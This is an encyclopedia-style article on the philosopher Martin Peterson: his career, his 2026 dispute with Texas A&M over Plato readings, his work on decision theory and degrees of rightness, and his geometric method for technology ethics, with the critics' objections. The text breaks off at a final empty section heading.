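# Martin Peterson: decision theorist and philosopher of technology

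## Career: from Stockholm to Texas

Martin Peterson (born 1975) is a Swedish-trained philosopher who works on decision theory, moral theory and the ethics of technology. In August 2026 he took up a chair in the ethics of artificial intelligence at Southern Methodist University (SMU) in Dallas, after twelve years as a professor of engineering ethics at Texas A&M University. He has written six books and, since 2019, a series of papers on how to align machines with human values and how to measure that alignment.

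Peterson started out in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose when outcomes are uncertain. A decision theorist usually begins with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Suppose an engineer can test a pump today or wait a week for a spare. The test has a 90 per cent chance of going well, an outcome worth 100, and a 10 per cent chance of wrecking the pump, worth −500. Its expected utility is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−500) = 90 − 50 = 40. If waiting is certain to lead to an outcome worth 60, an engineer who maximises expected utility waits, even though the test would probably go well.

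The rule of maximising expected utility does not specify how to value outcomes, so a miser and a saint can both follow it. Consequentialism is the moral theory that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. Since nobody knows the consequences for certain in advance, many consequentialists also calculate expected utility, but they value outcomes by how good they are overall, regardless of what the agent wants. Peterson has worked on both decision theory and consequentialism from the start of his career. In 2003, the year of his doctorate, he published an article on decision rules in *Erkenntnis* and another, "From consequentialism to utilitarianism", in *The Journal of Philosophy*.

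Value alignment means making an AI system act in accordance with human values. It raises the question about the numbers again in a practical form, because anyone who builds a machine to maximise something must first choose what it should maximise. The subject is therefore close to Peterson's training, but his employers probably influenced his move into it just as much. Apart from Cambridge, the universities where he held his main posts before 2026 either were technical universities or wanted him to teach ethics to engineers. He was teaching computer ethics at one of them ten years before his first article on alignment.

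### Sweden and Cambridge

Peterson took his MA at Stockholm University in 1998, according to his current curriculum vitae (SMU's *Martin Peterson*), or in 1997, according to an older one (Texas A&M University's *Martin Peterson*). From 1999 he worked at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, also in Stockholm, first as a doctoral student. He finished his thesis there for the licentiate, a Swedish degree on the way to the doctorate, in 2001, and his PhD thesis, *Transformative Decision Rules: Foundations and Applications*, in 2003. Transformative decision rules change the description of a decision problem before the agent chooses an act.

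Much of his other early work was about risk, and he wrote several papers on it with Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher at KTH. The topics were often familiar to safety regulators, such as when a risk is small enough to ignore, whether theories of moral rights can help in disputes over where to put a facility that nobody wants nearby, and how to evaluate the distribution of radiation doses across a group of people. In 2006 he argued in the journal *Risk Analysis* that the precautionary principle, a common rule of thumb for uncertain hazards, is incoherent.

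For some years after his doctorate, he held several jobs at once. He stayed at KTH part-time until 2009, first as a research fellow and then as a tenured assistant professor. He was also a tenured assistant professor at Luleå University of Technology, in the far north of Sweden, working up to three-quarters time between 2004 and 2008. From 2005 to 2008 he was on leave from KTH and held a research fellowship at Cambridge, where 4TU.Ethics and Technology's *Martin Peterson* places him in the Department of History and Philosophy of Science. From 2006 he was also Director of Studies in Philosophy at St Edmund's College, overseeing the college's philosophy students.

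Peterson spent these years mostly on research, and grants paid for much of it. Between 2004 and 2008 he led projects on incomparable risks (€340,000), lotteries in distributive ethics (€150,000), priorities in emergency planning (€120,000) and environmental risks (€55,000), and a small one on the ethics of hunting. At Luleå he supervised Nicolas Espinoza, who finished in 2008 and later wrote with him on degrees of rightness, the idea that an act can be partly right and partly wrong. Peterson's first book, *Non-Bayesian Decision Theory*, also came out in 2008.

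He also wrote for Swedish newspapers, and continued to after he left the country. In March 2006 he argued in *Dagens Nyheter* against giving people at the top of society priority for pandemic vaccine, and in January 2021 he argued in *Svenska Dagbladet* against ranking people by occupation for COVID-19 vaccination. In several articles from December 2009 he proposed an "anti-party" that would make the Sweden Democrats, a radical-right party, powerless in elected assemblies. In September 2006 he published "Pseudoscience at LTU?", whose title refers to Luleå University of Technology, one of his employers at the time.

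### Eindhoven and Texas A&M

In 2009 Peterson moved to Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands as an associate professor, and he became a full professor in 2013. The job involved much more teaching and management. He ran the Agora project for teaching ethics to engineering students and sat on the management team of the 3TU Centre for Ethics and Technology, a joint venture of the Dutch technical universities. His largest course, on the history and ethics of technology, had 1,283 students in spring 2013 and about 1,500 a year later, with more than fifteen instructors. He also taught the philosophy of risk to about five graduate students at a time.

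He also taught a course on computer ethics and law to about sixty students, first in 2009. In 2011 he co-authored one paper on whether there is an ethics of algorithms and another on whether technological artefacts can be moral agents. Neither is about value alignment, but they show that he was interested in the ethics of software well before the current wave of AI. He published two more books while at Eindhoven, *An Introduction to Decision Theory* (2009, with a second edition in 2017) and *The Dimensions of Consequentialism* (2013). The philosophy department at Konstanz held a two-day conference on the latter in November 2013, with ten invited speakers.

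Texas A&M hired him in 2014 for its Bovay chair, a professorship in the history and ethics of engineering. He taught Engineering Ethics, which had 643 students and three instructors in his first term and about 1,200 students and eight instructors by spring 2019. These figures cover the whole course, not just Peterson's own lectures. The numbers in his listings later fell to 479 in spring 2022 and about 250 in autumn 2025, and by then he was also teaching Contemporary Moral Issues, an introductory course with some 250 to 270 students. From 2018 to 2023 he co-led a $443,000 National Science Foundation project on preventing sexual harassment in scientific and engineering research.

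The chair also led to public work. Between 2021 and 2023, Peterson was an expert witness on engineering ethics in the court cases over the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. Flint had switched its source of raw water, and in 2014 and 2015 residents complained of raised levels of lead while several officials insisted that the water was safe and only looked and smelled bad. Peterson lectured on the case to about 400 engineers in New Orleans in March 2023. In his summary of a talk with the same title as the lecture, in Tulane Engineering Forum's *Martin Peterson, PhD* (2024), he judges the engineers and officials by the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers, which requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". He also claims that, since Flint, the society has read that clause as requiring steps that it did not require of engineers before.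 If he is right, a single case changed what a general principle requires. The relation between cases and principles is a main theme of his work on technology.

Peterson's first books in Texas were *The Ethics of Technology* (2017) and *Ethics for Engineers* (2019, second edition 2025). His sixth and latest book, *Ethics in the Gray Area* (2023), is on moral theory. He has also continued to work on decision theory. Since 2018 he has edited Elements in Decision Theory and Philosophy, a series of short books from Cambridge University Press, and he wrote the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on the St Petersburg paradox, a puzzle about a gamble with an infinite expected payoff.

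Peterson moved into AI research gradually. In June 2018 he gave a talk at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology titled "Autonomous Systems and the Value Alignment Problem", and he published his first article on the problem the next year. His later articles include a 2024 paper, written with the Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors, on measuring alignment. He sat on a committee for Texas A&M's AI initiative in 2023–2024 and co-chaired the university's group on AI ethics, governance and policy in 2025–2026. From 2024 he also chaired its Academic Freedom Council.

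### The Plato dispute and the move to Dallas

On 6 January 2026, a week before Contemporary Moral Issues was due to start, Peterson's head of department told him he could either drop his modules on "race ideology and gender ideology" and the Plato readings that might include these, or teach another course, according to the email in Leiter Reports' *Texas A&M University is no longer a real university* (2026). The readings were two passages on love from the *Symposium*.

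The policy behind the order dates from 13 November 2025, when the regents of the Texas A&M system barred courses from advocating such ideology, or topics related to sexual orientation or gender identity, without a campus president's approval (AP, 2025). FIRE's *Texas A&M University* (2026), a case page by a free-speech group, instead dates the policy to December, when the regents revised it. On 18 December, they limited exceptions to graduate and non-core courses, which excluded Peterson's core course (Texas A&M University System, *Minutes of the Special Meeting of the Board of Regents*, 2025).

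The university said in a statement printed in The Battalion, the student newspaper, that it would teach Plato in other courses and that the modules had been added since the regents' vote. Peterson says in The College Fix's *Is Plato really cancelled?* that only the Plato reading was new. His email submitting the syllabus, written before the order, supports his account because it mentions minor adjustments to the race and gender module.

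Peterson kept the course but replaced the module with lectures on free speech and academic freedom. According to his letter in Leiter Reports' *Professor Peterson at Texas A&M revises his syllabus* (2026), the required text was a *New York Times* report on his case. In April he announced his resignation, effective 31 July. He wrote in PEN America's *Snapshots of Censorship* that he could not in good conscience stay at a university where administrators cancelled classes and colleagues quietly changed their syllabi without being ordered to.

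SMU had been looking for someone since December 2024, a year before the dispute. Its job description, *Elizabeth Scurlock University Chair* (2024), advertises one of the university's two endowed university-level professorships, whose holder reports directly to the provost. SMU wanted an active researcher in ethics with an emphasis on AI, in any specialism within that area. It also wanted a public intellectual who would work with companies and city governments around Dallas, help to design courses, and speak for ethics nationally and abroad. Little of this calls for a decision theorist in particular, and Peterson's large engineering courses, newspaper articles and work on Flint fit the description at least as well as his formal papers do.

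One of his first public appearances in the new post returned to the subject of Texas A&M. SMU announced a lecture by him for 10 November 2026 on how students and faculty should respond to censorship by their own institution. SMU's *Plato and the Ethics of Permissible Resistance* sets out his argument in advance. He rejects anticipatory obedience, doing what the authorities seem to want before they demand it, because it extends the censorship. He objects to civil disobedience on decision-theoretic grounds, because its expected benefits in a university may be small compared with the risks to the person who tries it. He faults malicious compliance, which means following a rule in bad faith to cause disruption, because of the bad faith. He prefers what he calls dissenting compliance, in which people obey the policy and say publicly, with some humour if possible, that they think it is wrong.

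His own revised syllabus, which marked the censored material in red, is an obvious example of dissenting compliance, though not everyone at Texas A&M saw it that way. In a message to the faculty quoted in Daily Nous' *A Dishonest Response from TAMU President Tommy Williams* (2026), Williams, the interim president, denied that the university was banning Plato altogether and complained of "stunts intended to create this kind of noise". Dissenting compliance can look much like malicious compliance from the outside. Peterson distinguishes them by the good faith of the person who complies, which an administrator who already suspects a stunt is unlikely to assume.

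## Rational choice and degrees of rightness

### Rules that redescribe the problem

Peterson's case against civil disobedience on campus compares its expected benefits with its risks. Such a comparison first requires describing the available acts, the relevant states of the world, the probability of each state and the value of each outcome. Peterson's doctoral thesis, *Transformative Decision Rules* (2003), is about rules for changing this description before applying an ordinary decision rule, such as maximising expected utility, to choose an act.

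Several familiar principles are transformative rules. The principle of insufficient reason gives all states the same probability when the agent has no evidence about them. The de minimis principle removes risks that are too improbable to consider. The merger rule, which Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa proposed in the 1950s, combines two states into one if every act has the same outcome in both.

The order in which an agent applies these rules can decide what she should do, even though each rule sounds harmless. Suppose act A yields 0, 0 and 12 in three possible states, act B yields 5 in all of them, and the agent knows nothing about the probabilities. If she applies insufficient reason first, each state gets a probability of 1/3, so A is worth (0 + 0 + 12)/3 = 4 and she should choose B. Merging the first two states afterwards changes nothing, because the merged state keeps its probability of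 2/3. If she merges them first, insufficient reason gives each of the two remaining states a probability of 1/2, so A is worth 6 and she should choose A.

Peterson and Hansson (2005), in *Order-Independent Transformative Decision Rules*, studied sets of rules free of this problem. They call a set order-independent if the order in which the agent applies the rules makes no difference, and they characterise such sets with a single axiom. Their result also repaired a fault that the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld had found in an earlier set of Peterson's axioms. Insufficient reason and unrestricted merging cannot both belong to an order-independent set. The conflict arises when the agent merges states that have no probabilities yet, so one remedy is to allow a merger only when she can add the two states' probabilities. Even then she may not end up with one correct description of her problem. Peterson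 argues in the thesis that in general no single description is strictly better than all the others.

### From outcomes to acts

Peterson also used transformative rules to defend the principle of maximising expected utility, which his thesis breaks down into a sequence of such rules. The oldest defence of the principle is that following it works out best in the long run. Peterson (2002) rejects this defence in *Utilitarism och beslutsteori*, a Swedish article on utilitarianism and decision theory, because most decisions come up only once or a few times. Modern defences start from axioms. The orthodox view, as Easwaran describes it in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, takes preferences over acts with uncertain outcomes as fundamental. A theorem then shows that if these preferences satisfy certain axioms, a probability function and a utility function can represent them. The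 agent chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, but the probabilities and utilities are derived from her preferences and do not explain them.

Peterson objects that orthodox decision theory gives a decision maker no guidance. His textbook gives the example of a forty-year-old woman wondering whether to divorce her husband, which the forum post *A novel approach to axiomatic decision theory* quotes at length. The orthodox theorist asks for her preferences over a very large set of risky acts, including the divorce itself, and checks that they are consistent. If she could state those preferences, she would not need advice. Peterson would have her assign utilities to the possible outcomes and probabilities to the states, and work out from these what to do. He calls this the ex ante approach and the orthodox one ex post.

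He still has to show why she should combine the numbers by taking the expected utility. He does this in "From outcomes to acts" (2004), which, according to its abstract on PhilArchive, starts from preferences among outcomes. The main axioms, put informally, are these:

1. If all the possible outcomes of an act have the same utility, the act has that utility too.
2. If one act leads to a better outcome than another in every state, it is the better act.
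3. Splitting a state into several states with the same outcomes and the same total probability changes nothing.
4. If two outcomes of an act are equally probable and one gets slightly worse, some improvement in the other, perhaps a very large one, makes up for it exactly.

The fourth axiom does not specify how large the improvement must be, but the second axiom determines this if the compensation for a loss depends only on the size of the loss. Take an act with two equally probable outcomes, both worth 6, and suppose that a loss of 1 in either outcome requires a gain of 2 in the other. One trade gives 5 and 8, and a second in the opposite direction gives 7 and 7. The act should still be as good as it was at the start, but it is now better in every state, which contradicts the second axiom. A compensation smaller than the loss leads to the opposite contradiction, so the compensation must equal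 the loss. An even chance of 10 or 4 is therefore as good as 7 for certain, and 7 is its expected utility. If the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, the third axiom allows the agent to split the first state in two and treat all three states alike.

Someone who is cautious about risk can resist this by denying that the compensation depends only on the size of the loss. She may want more compensation for a loss in her worst outcome than for the same loss in her best outcome. One commenter on the forum post thought the fourth axiom looked circular. That seems too harsh, since the axiom alone does not fix the rate of exchange. But a rate that is the same at every level of utility already excludes most of what a cautious person believes.

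Peterson's argument arrives at the same principle as his predecessors' arguments, that of maximizing expected utility, but assumes less. It does not use the independence axiom, on which most earlier arguments depend. Independence means, roughly, that whatever two acts have in common should not affect the choice between them. Many people violate it in the Allais paradox. They prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, yet they also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Peterson claims in the thesis that his axioms resolve the paradox and that the standard ones cannot resolve it in the same way. However, the principle of maximizing expected utility implies independence, so no fixed utilities for these sums would make both preferences rational.

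Peterson (2008), in *Non-Bayesian Decision Theory*, developed the approach at book length and combined it with his account of how to describe decision problems. The title is a little misleading, because he keeps subjective probabilities and expected utility. But he rejects deriving either from preferences over acts, so he needs another way to measure utility. Orthodox theorists measure how much better one outcome is than another by the risks a person would take to get it. Peterson instead uses the agent's uncertainty about her own choices. If she thinks she is twice as likely to pick the salmon as the tuna, the salmon has twice the utility.

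This fails when she is certain what she would pick, as most people are between $20 and $30. Peterson proposes comparing both sums with a third thing, such as a photo of a beloved cat. Suppose she would take $20 over the photo with probability 1/4 and $30 over the photo with probability 1/2. If the photo is worth 1, then $20 is worth 1/3 and $30 is worth 1. One commenter on the forum post pointed out that by the same method she should take $20 over $30 one time in four, although she is sure she never would. Another tried to save the proposal by using only the probabilities she had before she worked out her utilities. Those probabilities would have to be perfectly consistent with one another, and people's guesses about their own choices probably are not.

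The philosopher Mikaël Cozic reviewed *Non-Bayesian Decision Theory* in *Economics and Philosophy* in 2011. In the extract on the publisher's page, he praises the book's clarity and its command of formal and conceptual issues, and expects it to please readers puzzled by how decision theory usually proceeds. Publishers usually choose favourable extracts, so this is weak evidence that the argument persuaded him. The forum post mentions a writer who called the ex ante approach controversial in 2012, but the poster had found no published rebuttal of the 2004 article.

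Peterson's textbook, *An Introduction to Decision Theory* (2009), reached far more readers. It covers choice under risk and under ignorance, utility, probability, game theory and social choice. It also includes a shorter, less formal version of the 2004 axioms. Peterson presents the orthodox theory as well and discusses the dispute between the two approaches.

### Several dimensions of rightness

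Peterson's decision theory was at first also a moral theory. In *Utilitarism och beslutsteori* he argued that one ought to do what one has most reason to do, that reasons must be knowable to the agent, and that utilitarianism is therefore false, since nobody can know which act will have the best consequences. He held that one should instead maximise expected value for everyone affected, using one's own beliefs about the available acts, the states and the outcomes. Gren (2003), in *Beslutsmetoder och riktighetskriterier*, replied with the example of a man who presses a red button marked "Coffee" and starts a nuclear war. On Peterson's view, the man acted rightly. Gren also imagined a person who wrongly believes that her only options are to kill one man or to kill another. On Peterson's view, she ought to carry out one of the killings.

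By the time of *The Dimensions of Consequentialism* (2013), Peterson no longer held that expected value determines what is right. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* sums up its theory in three claims: the rightness of an act depends on several irreducible moral aspects, the relation "at least as good consequences as" does not rank all acts, and rightness and wrongness come in degrees. The aspects Peterson discusses most are well-being, equality and risk.

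Suppose one act gives two people 8 and 2 units of well-being, and another gives them 4 each. The first has the larger total, 10 against 8, but it leaves a gap of 6 between them. Many egalitarian consequentialists would combine well-being and equality into one score, such as the total minus w times the gap, where w is the weight of equality. The first act then scores 10 − 6w and the second scores 8, so the first is right if w is below 1/3 and wrong if w is above it. Peterson denies that any such weight settles which act is right. In his view, each act is somewhat right and somewhat wrong, because the first is best for well-being and the second is best for equality.

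One of his reasons is that a single score produces sudden jumps in the verdict. If w is 0.3, the first act scores 8.2 and is right. If the poorer person then loses 0.2 units, the score falls to 7.94 and the act becomes simply wrong, although hardly anything has changed. Peterson thinks a verdict in degrees would follow the facts more closely. In a similar example with a third, compromise option that does fairly well on both aspects, he suggests that the compromise might be right to degree 0.9 and the two extremes to degree 0.5. He offers these numbers as an illustration and does not calculate them from a formula.

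The papers from the Konstanz workshop on the book appeared in *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice* in 2016, together with Peterson's reply, also titled *The Dimensions of Consequentialism*. Two of the critics wanted to keep ordinary, all-or-nothing rightness. Thomas Schmidt would call an act right or wrong and mention the conflicting aspects alongside the verdict. Crisp (2016), in *Rightness, Parsimony, and Consequentialism*, defended the standard view against the charge of sudden jumps. He also pointed out that the agent has already considered the loss of equality in reaching her verdict, so the verdict does not have to show it. In a separate paper, Andrić and Tanyi (2016) concluded that even people who believe in several moral aspects should accept all-or-nothing verdicts.

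Peterson answered that a conflict between aspects should make a difference to what people do. Someone who fully believes that it will not rain has no reason to carry an umbrella, even if she remembers some evidence for rain. Similarly, someone who concludes that an act is simply right will just do it, and the conflict she noted will have no effect. He thinks she should instead choose at random among all the acts that are right to some degree, so that every aspect influences her choice as much as it should. If two campus canteens are each best in one respect, she should have lunch in each about half the time.

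This works better for lunches than for choices that come up only once. Campbell Brown objected that tossing a coin does not spread an act over two options the way a person can spread her belief over two hypotheses, because once the coin lands she does one completely and the other not at all. Peterson replied that the act includes the deliberation before it, during which she is uncertain what she will do. But the person who ends up with 2 units in the earlier example gains nothing from the agent's uncertainty beforehand. An agent who randomises will also sometimes do something that is right to degree 0.5 when she could have done something right to degree 0.9, so if this is the practical difference that degrees make, it is not obviously an improvement.

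Frances Howard-Snyder accepted degrees of rightness but argued in *Degrees and Dimensions of Rightness* (2016) that doing one's best is always entirely right. In her view, a professor who gives a student a B should be able to explain how she could have earned an A. Peterson replied that some students could not have earned an A, and that this is no reason to lower the standard. He held that an act is entirely right only if it is best in every respect, and that sometimes no such act exists. He accepted that "ought" then does not always imply "can". In 2002 he had cited the principle that it does in support of his case against utilitarianism, using the philosopher Lars Bergström's example that nobody has a duty to buy the winning lottery ticket, because nobody knows which one it is.

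His treatment of risk was the hardest part to defend. He proposed that, with respect to risk, an act is right to a degree equal to the probability that it will produce the most well-being. Andrić and Tanyi tested this on a well-known case. A doctor can give a patient a drug that is certain to cure her partially, or one of two others. One of those will cure her completely and the other will kill her, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. On Peterson's proposal, giving either dangerous drug is half right, since each has a probability of 1/2 of being the best choice, while giving the safe drug is entirely wrong because it has no chance of being the best. Peterson admitted that this is somewhat counterintuitive, but defended it as an improvement on the view that one of the dangerous drugs is simply right, though nobody knows which. Under the principle of maximising expected utility, which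 he had spent his first decade defending, the doctor should give the safe drug if death is bad enough.

### The gray area and the dutilitarian compromise

In *Ethics in the Gray Area* (2023), Peterson separated degrees of rightness from consequentialism. His "gradualist hypothesis" is that our moral language includes, and should include, concepts such as "somewhat right" and "almost entirely right", and that some acts really fit them. Someone who believes in duties or rights can accept both claims.

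The book also brought in a new kind of evidence. In 2013 Peterson had presented one premise as a claim about how people ought to use moral terms, whatever they actually say. In the book, he argued that meaning tracks use. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, his article "Moral Rightness Comes in Degrees" argues that if nearly all competent speakers often describe acts as partly right and partly wrong, this is a sign that the concepts come in degrees. He supports this with survey data, which take up much of the book's first chapter. The surveys bear only on the first part of the hypothesis. Peterson notes that the word "unicorn" has a meaning although there are no unicorns.

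He also distinguishes degrees of rightness from vagueness. A noisy party is clearly not wrong at 8 pm and clearly wrong at 3 am, but around midnight it may be indeterminate whether it is wrong. In contrast, it can be quite definite that an act is somewhat right and somewhat wrong, because two sound moral considerations conflict.

Peterson's main practical example is abortion. In 2011 he and Nicolas Espinoza, his former doctoral student, argued in *Dagens Nyheter* that some abortions fall in a gray area. A Swedish cabinet minister answered that the law on abortion has no gray area, so morality cannot have one either. In the preface, Peterson rightly calls this a weak argument. He hopes that verdicts that come in degrees will make such debates less polarized, and in the last chapter he explores this idea with computer simulations of how opinions spread. They might not help, because someone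 who believes that abortion kills an innocent person is unlikely to accept "somewhat wrong" as middle ground.

In "Dutilitarianism" (2025), Peterson tried to show that some moral theorists have to accept degrees. The name stands for a compromise in which the rightness of an act depends on both consequences and duties. Seidel (2026), in *How to make progress in moral theory*, sets out the argument, which adapts a theorem about voting by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Peterson treats moral theories as voters and acts as candidates. He shows that, with at least three acts, no method of combining the theories can meet four conditions at once:

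- the combined theory ranks all acts, and does so consistently;
- its ranking of any two acts depends only on how the original theories rank those two;
- it agrees with the original theories whenever they all agree;
- no single theory always gets its way.

Suppose utilitarianism ranks act x above y and y above z, while a theory of duty ranks y above z and z above x. An even-handed compromise might declare a tie wherever the two theories disagree. Then x ties with both y and z, so y must tie with z, which contradicts the ranking of y above z that both theories share. The contradiction disappears if the compromise leaves x unranked against y and z instead. Peterson therefore drops the requirement that the combined theory rank all acts, and he takes the unranked cases to be those in which acts are somewhat right and somewhat wrong.

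That last step needs a further argument. In his previous book, *Ethics in the Gray Area*, Peterson points out that incomparable values are compatible with all-or-nothing rightness, since one can call an act right whenever no alternative is definitely better. In the small case, x and y would both be right and z would be wrong, with no degrees of rightness.

Seidel challenges earlier steps in the argument. He thinks a combined theory could always give the same verdicts as utilitarianism and still be a real compromise, since duties might be what makes some acts right when the two theories agree. This is a weak compromise, because the verdict would still be utilitarian whenever they disagreed. His doubt about the second condition is more damaging. In many moral theories, especially about future populations, the evaluation of each act depends on all the options, so a dutilitarian could drop that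 condition and keep a complete ranking. He also notes that if the philosopher Erik Carlson and others are right to doubt that degrees of rightness make sense, anyone Peterson has convinced that the compromise needs them should give up the compromise.

Peterson answered his critics in the same journal in 2026 with "The dutilitarian compromise and degrees of rightness".

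## Moral principles as regions around typical cases

### Judging technologies without an agreed theory

Peterson tried to do without rival moral theories in *The Ethics of Technology* (2017), eight years before "Dutilitarianism" attempted to combine them. Philosophers still disagree about whether consequences, duties or something else make acts right, but engineers and governments have to decide what to do about issues such as nuclear power and internet censorship. In *Moralens geometri* (2017), a Swedish article introducing the book's method, Peterson argues that applied ethics should ask which acts we have the strongest moral reasons to believe are right, given limited and sometimes unreliable information.

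Peterson rejects the decision-theoretic approach of giving each moral theory a probability and choosing the act with the highest expected moral value. It requires a common scale of value for all the theories, and nobody knows how much well-being in a utilitarian's sense equals one broken promise in a theory of duty. He is also dissatisfied with the approach to medical ethics that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress popularized. They balance a few "mid-level" principles, such as autonomy and justice, against one another in each case. Peterson complains that the talk of weight and balance becomes vague when someone asks what it means.

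He keeps mid-level principles but tries to drop the balancing. His five principles are domain-specific, which means that they cover one field, technology, and not all of ethics. Where one of them applies, a technological intervention is morally right only if it meets that principle's condition:

- **Cost-benefit:** its net surplus of benefits over costs, counting everyone affected, is at least as large as that of every alternative.
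- **Precaution:** it comes with reasonable precautionary measures against uncertain but non-negligible threats.
- **Sustainability:** it causes no significant long-term depletion of natural, social or economic resources.
- **Autonomy:** it does not reduce the independence, self-governance or freedom of the people it affects.
- **Fairness:** it creates no unfair inequalities among the people it affects.

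In *The Ethics of Technology*, a review with the same title as the book, Shea (2019) explains that ideally exactly one principle applies to each case and the other four have no weight. The hard part is then finding out which one.

### Drawing the map

Peterson's answer starts from Aristotle's advice to "treat like cases alike". Casuists, whose tradition is associated with Catholic moral thought, extend this advice to cases that are only partly alike by comparing new cases with familiar ones. Critics object that casuistry is imprecise and neglects principles. Peterson tries to answer both objections with the theory of conceptual spaces, which Peter Gärdenfors developed to explain how people form concepts. The theory treats a concept as a region in a space where distance represents dissimilarity. Light blue is close to ice blue and far from mahogany red. A child can classify a penguin as a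 bird without knowing a definition, because the penguin is more like a crow than like a typical fish. Gärdenfors did not apply the theory to ethics, but Peterson treats moral principles as regions in a space where the points are cases.

The geometric method begins with paradigm cases, in which there is little or no doubt about what to do and why. A paradigm case for the precautionary principle is the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, which went ahead although an engineer had warned, without data to prove it, that a seal might leak in cold weather. A researcher can choose the paradigm cases in advance, or collect cases to which a principle clearly applies and take their average position on the map as the paradigm.

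People then compare the cases two at a time and rate their moral similarity on a scale from 0 (fully alike) to 7 (no similarity). Ten cases make 45 pairs. Multidimensional scaling, a standard statistical technique, turns these ratings into a map in which the distances between cases match the ratings as closely as possible. An exact match may require many dimensions (Peterson says up to 44 for ten cases, though ten points never need more than nine). He uses two or three and accepts some distortion, as mapmakers do when they flatten the globe.

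The last step divides the map into Voronoi regions, each containing all the points closer to one paradigm case than to any other. A new case falls under the principle of the nearest paradigm.

In an invented example, the paradigm case for the cost-benefit principle lies at (2, 2), the one for the precautionary principle at (8, 4), and a new case, a plan to fly delivery drones over a town, at (4, 5). The new case is √(2² + 3²) = √13, or about 3.6, from the cost-benefit paradigm and √(4² + 1²) = √17, or about 4.1, from the precautionary one. It is closer to the cost-benefit paradigm, so that principle applies, and the plan is right only if no alternative has a larger net benefit.

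A principle can have more than one paradigm case, which allows regions to overlap. Suppose precaution has a second paradigm at (5, 7), a distance of 2.2 from the drones. The drones then fall under cost-benefit if the town uses the first precautionary paradigm and under precaution if it uses the second. Peterson gives both paradigms equal standing, so both principles apply. If they conflict, flying the drones is somewhat right and somewhat wrong, as those terms are used in his earlier work on degrees of rightness. He treats cases exactly on a border the same way.

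### Similar in what respect?

Doubling the scale of the second dimension moves the drones to (4, 10) and the original two paradigms to (2, 4) and (8, 8). The drones are then about 6.3 from the cost-benefit paradigm and 4.5 from the precaution paradigm, so precaution applies, although nothing about the drones has changed. If the second dimension stands for uncertainty, the doubling represents someone who gives uncertainty twice as much weight when she compares cases.

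Gert-Jan Lokhorst (2018), a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, raised this problem in a review of the book. He asked in what respect two cases are supposed to be morally similar, and listed more than a hundred virtues, from acceptance to zeal, to show how many answers there are. Kristin Shrader-Frechette had already made the same objection in her 2017 review, *The Ethics of Technology*. One respondent may compare two cases by how catastrophic the consequences could be and another by how fair they are. She argued that these respondents would be using the label "moral similarity" for different concepts, and that there would be little reason to average their answers.

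Peterson had anticipated the objection in the book, where he doubted that people can compare cases accurately along dimensions a researcher fixes in advance. Shrader-Frechette answered that this doubt gives no reason to trust their comparisons when the dimensions are unspecified. In his 2018 reply to critics, whose abstract is on PhilPeople, Peterson wrote that the objections to multidimensional scaling show a lack of familiarity with a widely used technique.

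He is right about the technique. Researchers often use it because they do not know which features people rely on, so they let respondents compare cases in any respect and interpret the dimensions afterwards. But these researchers usually want only to describe how people see things, whereas Peterson wants to find out which principle an engineer should apply. If half the respondents compared cases by uncertainty and half by fairness, the average map might represent nobody's moral view. Peterson would need a further argument to show that the engineer should follow it.

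### What the experiments found

Peterson reports three surveys. In one, 583 of his students at Texas A&M rated how similar ten cases were to one another, with 30 to 52 students rating each pair, and chose one of the five principles for each case. For Challenger, 89.5 per cent chose precaution. In all but two cases, most students chose the principle in whose region the case lay on the resulting map. The two exceptions were precautionary cases that fell in the regions for sustainability and fairness. In another survey, 240 philosophers gave almost the same similarity judgments as the students.

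This fit partly results from how Peterson drew the map, because he placed each paradigm at the average position of the cases to which most students applied its principle. The philosophers also agreed less about one of his paradigms, with only 41 per cent applying sustainability to a climate change case that he considers typical of it. He suggested that this might be partly because many of them were American, and Americans tend to be sceptical about climate change. Shea doubted that professional philosophers shared this scepticism.

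Peterson ran another study with the psychologist Steven Verheyen to answer his critics with new data. In *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?* (Verheyen and Peterson 2020), 475 engineering students each compared all 45 pairs of ten cases, two for each principle, and picked a principle, or none, for each case. One group compared the cases before seeing the principles and the other afterwards. The researchers removed students who failed attention checks, did not understand the instructions or admitted that they had not tried hard enough, which left 392.

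In both groups, the most popular principle for every case was the one the researchers had intended. In the group that saw the principles first, the share choosing it ranged from 46 per cent, for a case about the cost of carbon emissions, to 86 per cent, for Challenger. The two cases for each principle also lay close together on a three-dimensional map, whichever task came first. This is good evidence that the students had not simply learned the similarities from the list of principles. In two dimensions, however, the cases for autonomy and fairness overlapped, and Verheyen and Peterson concede that this could be a reason to have four principles instead of five.

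Shrader-Frechette worried about differences between individuals, and the results on this are mixed. The averaged judgments had a reliability of 0.99, so another group of the same size would probably produce almost the same averages. But the judgments of individual students correlated at only 0.29 on average in one group and 0.23 in the other. The high reliability does not show that the students saw the cases in the same way, because averaging cancels out a lot of disagreement. By the standard formula, 173 people whose judgments correlate at 0.29 produce averages with a reliability of about 0.99. Only 9 per cent of the students assigned all ten cases to the intended principles.

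Verheyen and Peterson also fitted the map to each student by stretching or shrinking its dimensions. None of the students they analysed had a weight close to zero on any dimension, so every dimension of the common map helped describe each student's answers. But the drone example shows that stretching a dimension can change which principle applies.

The map is also less reliable at long distances than at short ones. When the researchers used one case per principle instead of two, most of the maps failed a test for structure beyond chance. The structure seems to come mainly from the closeness of the two cases in each pair. This is a problem in practice, because a difficult new case will often be some distance from every paradigm.

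### Loaded cases and missing principles

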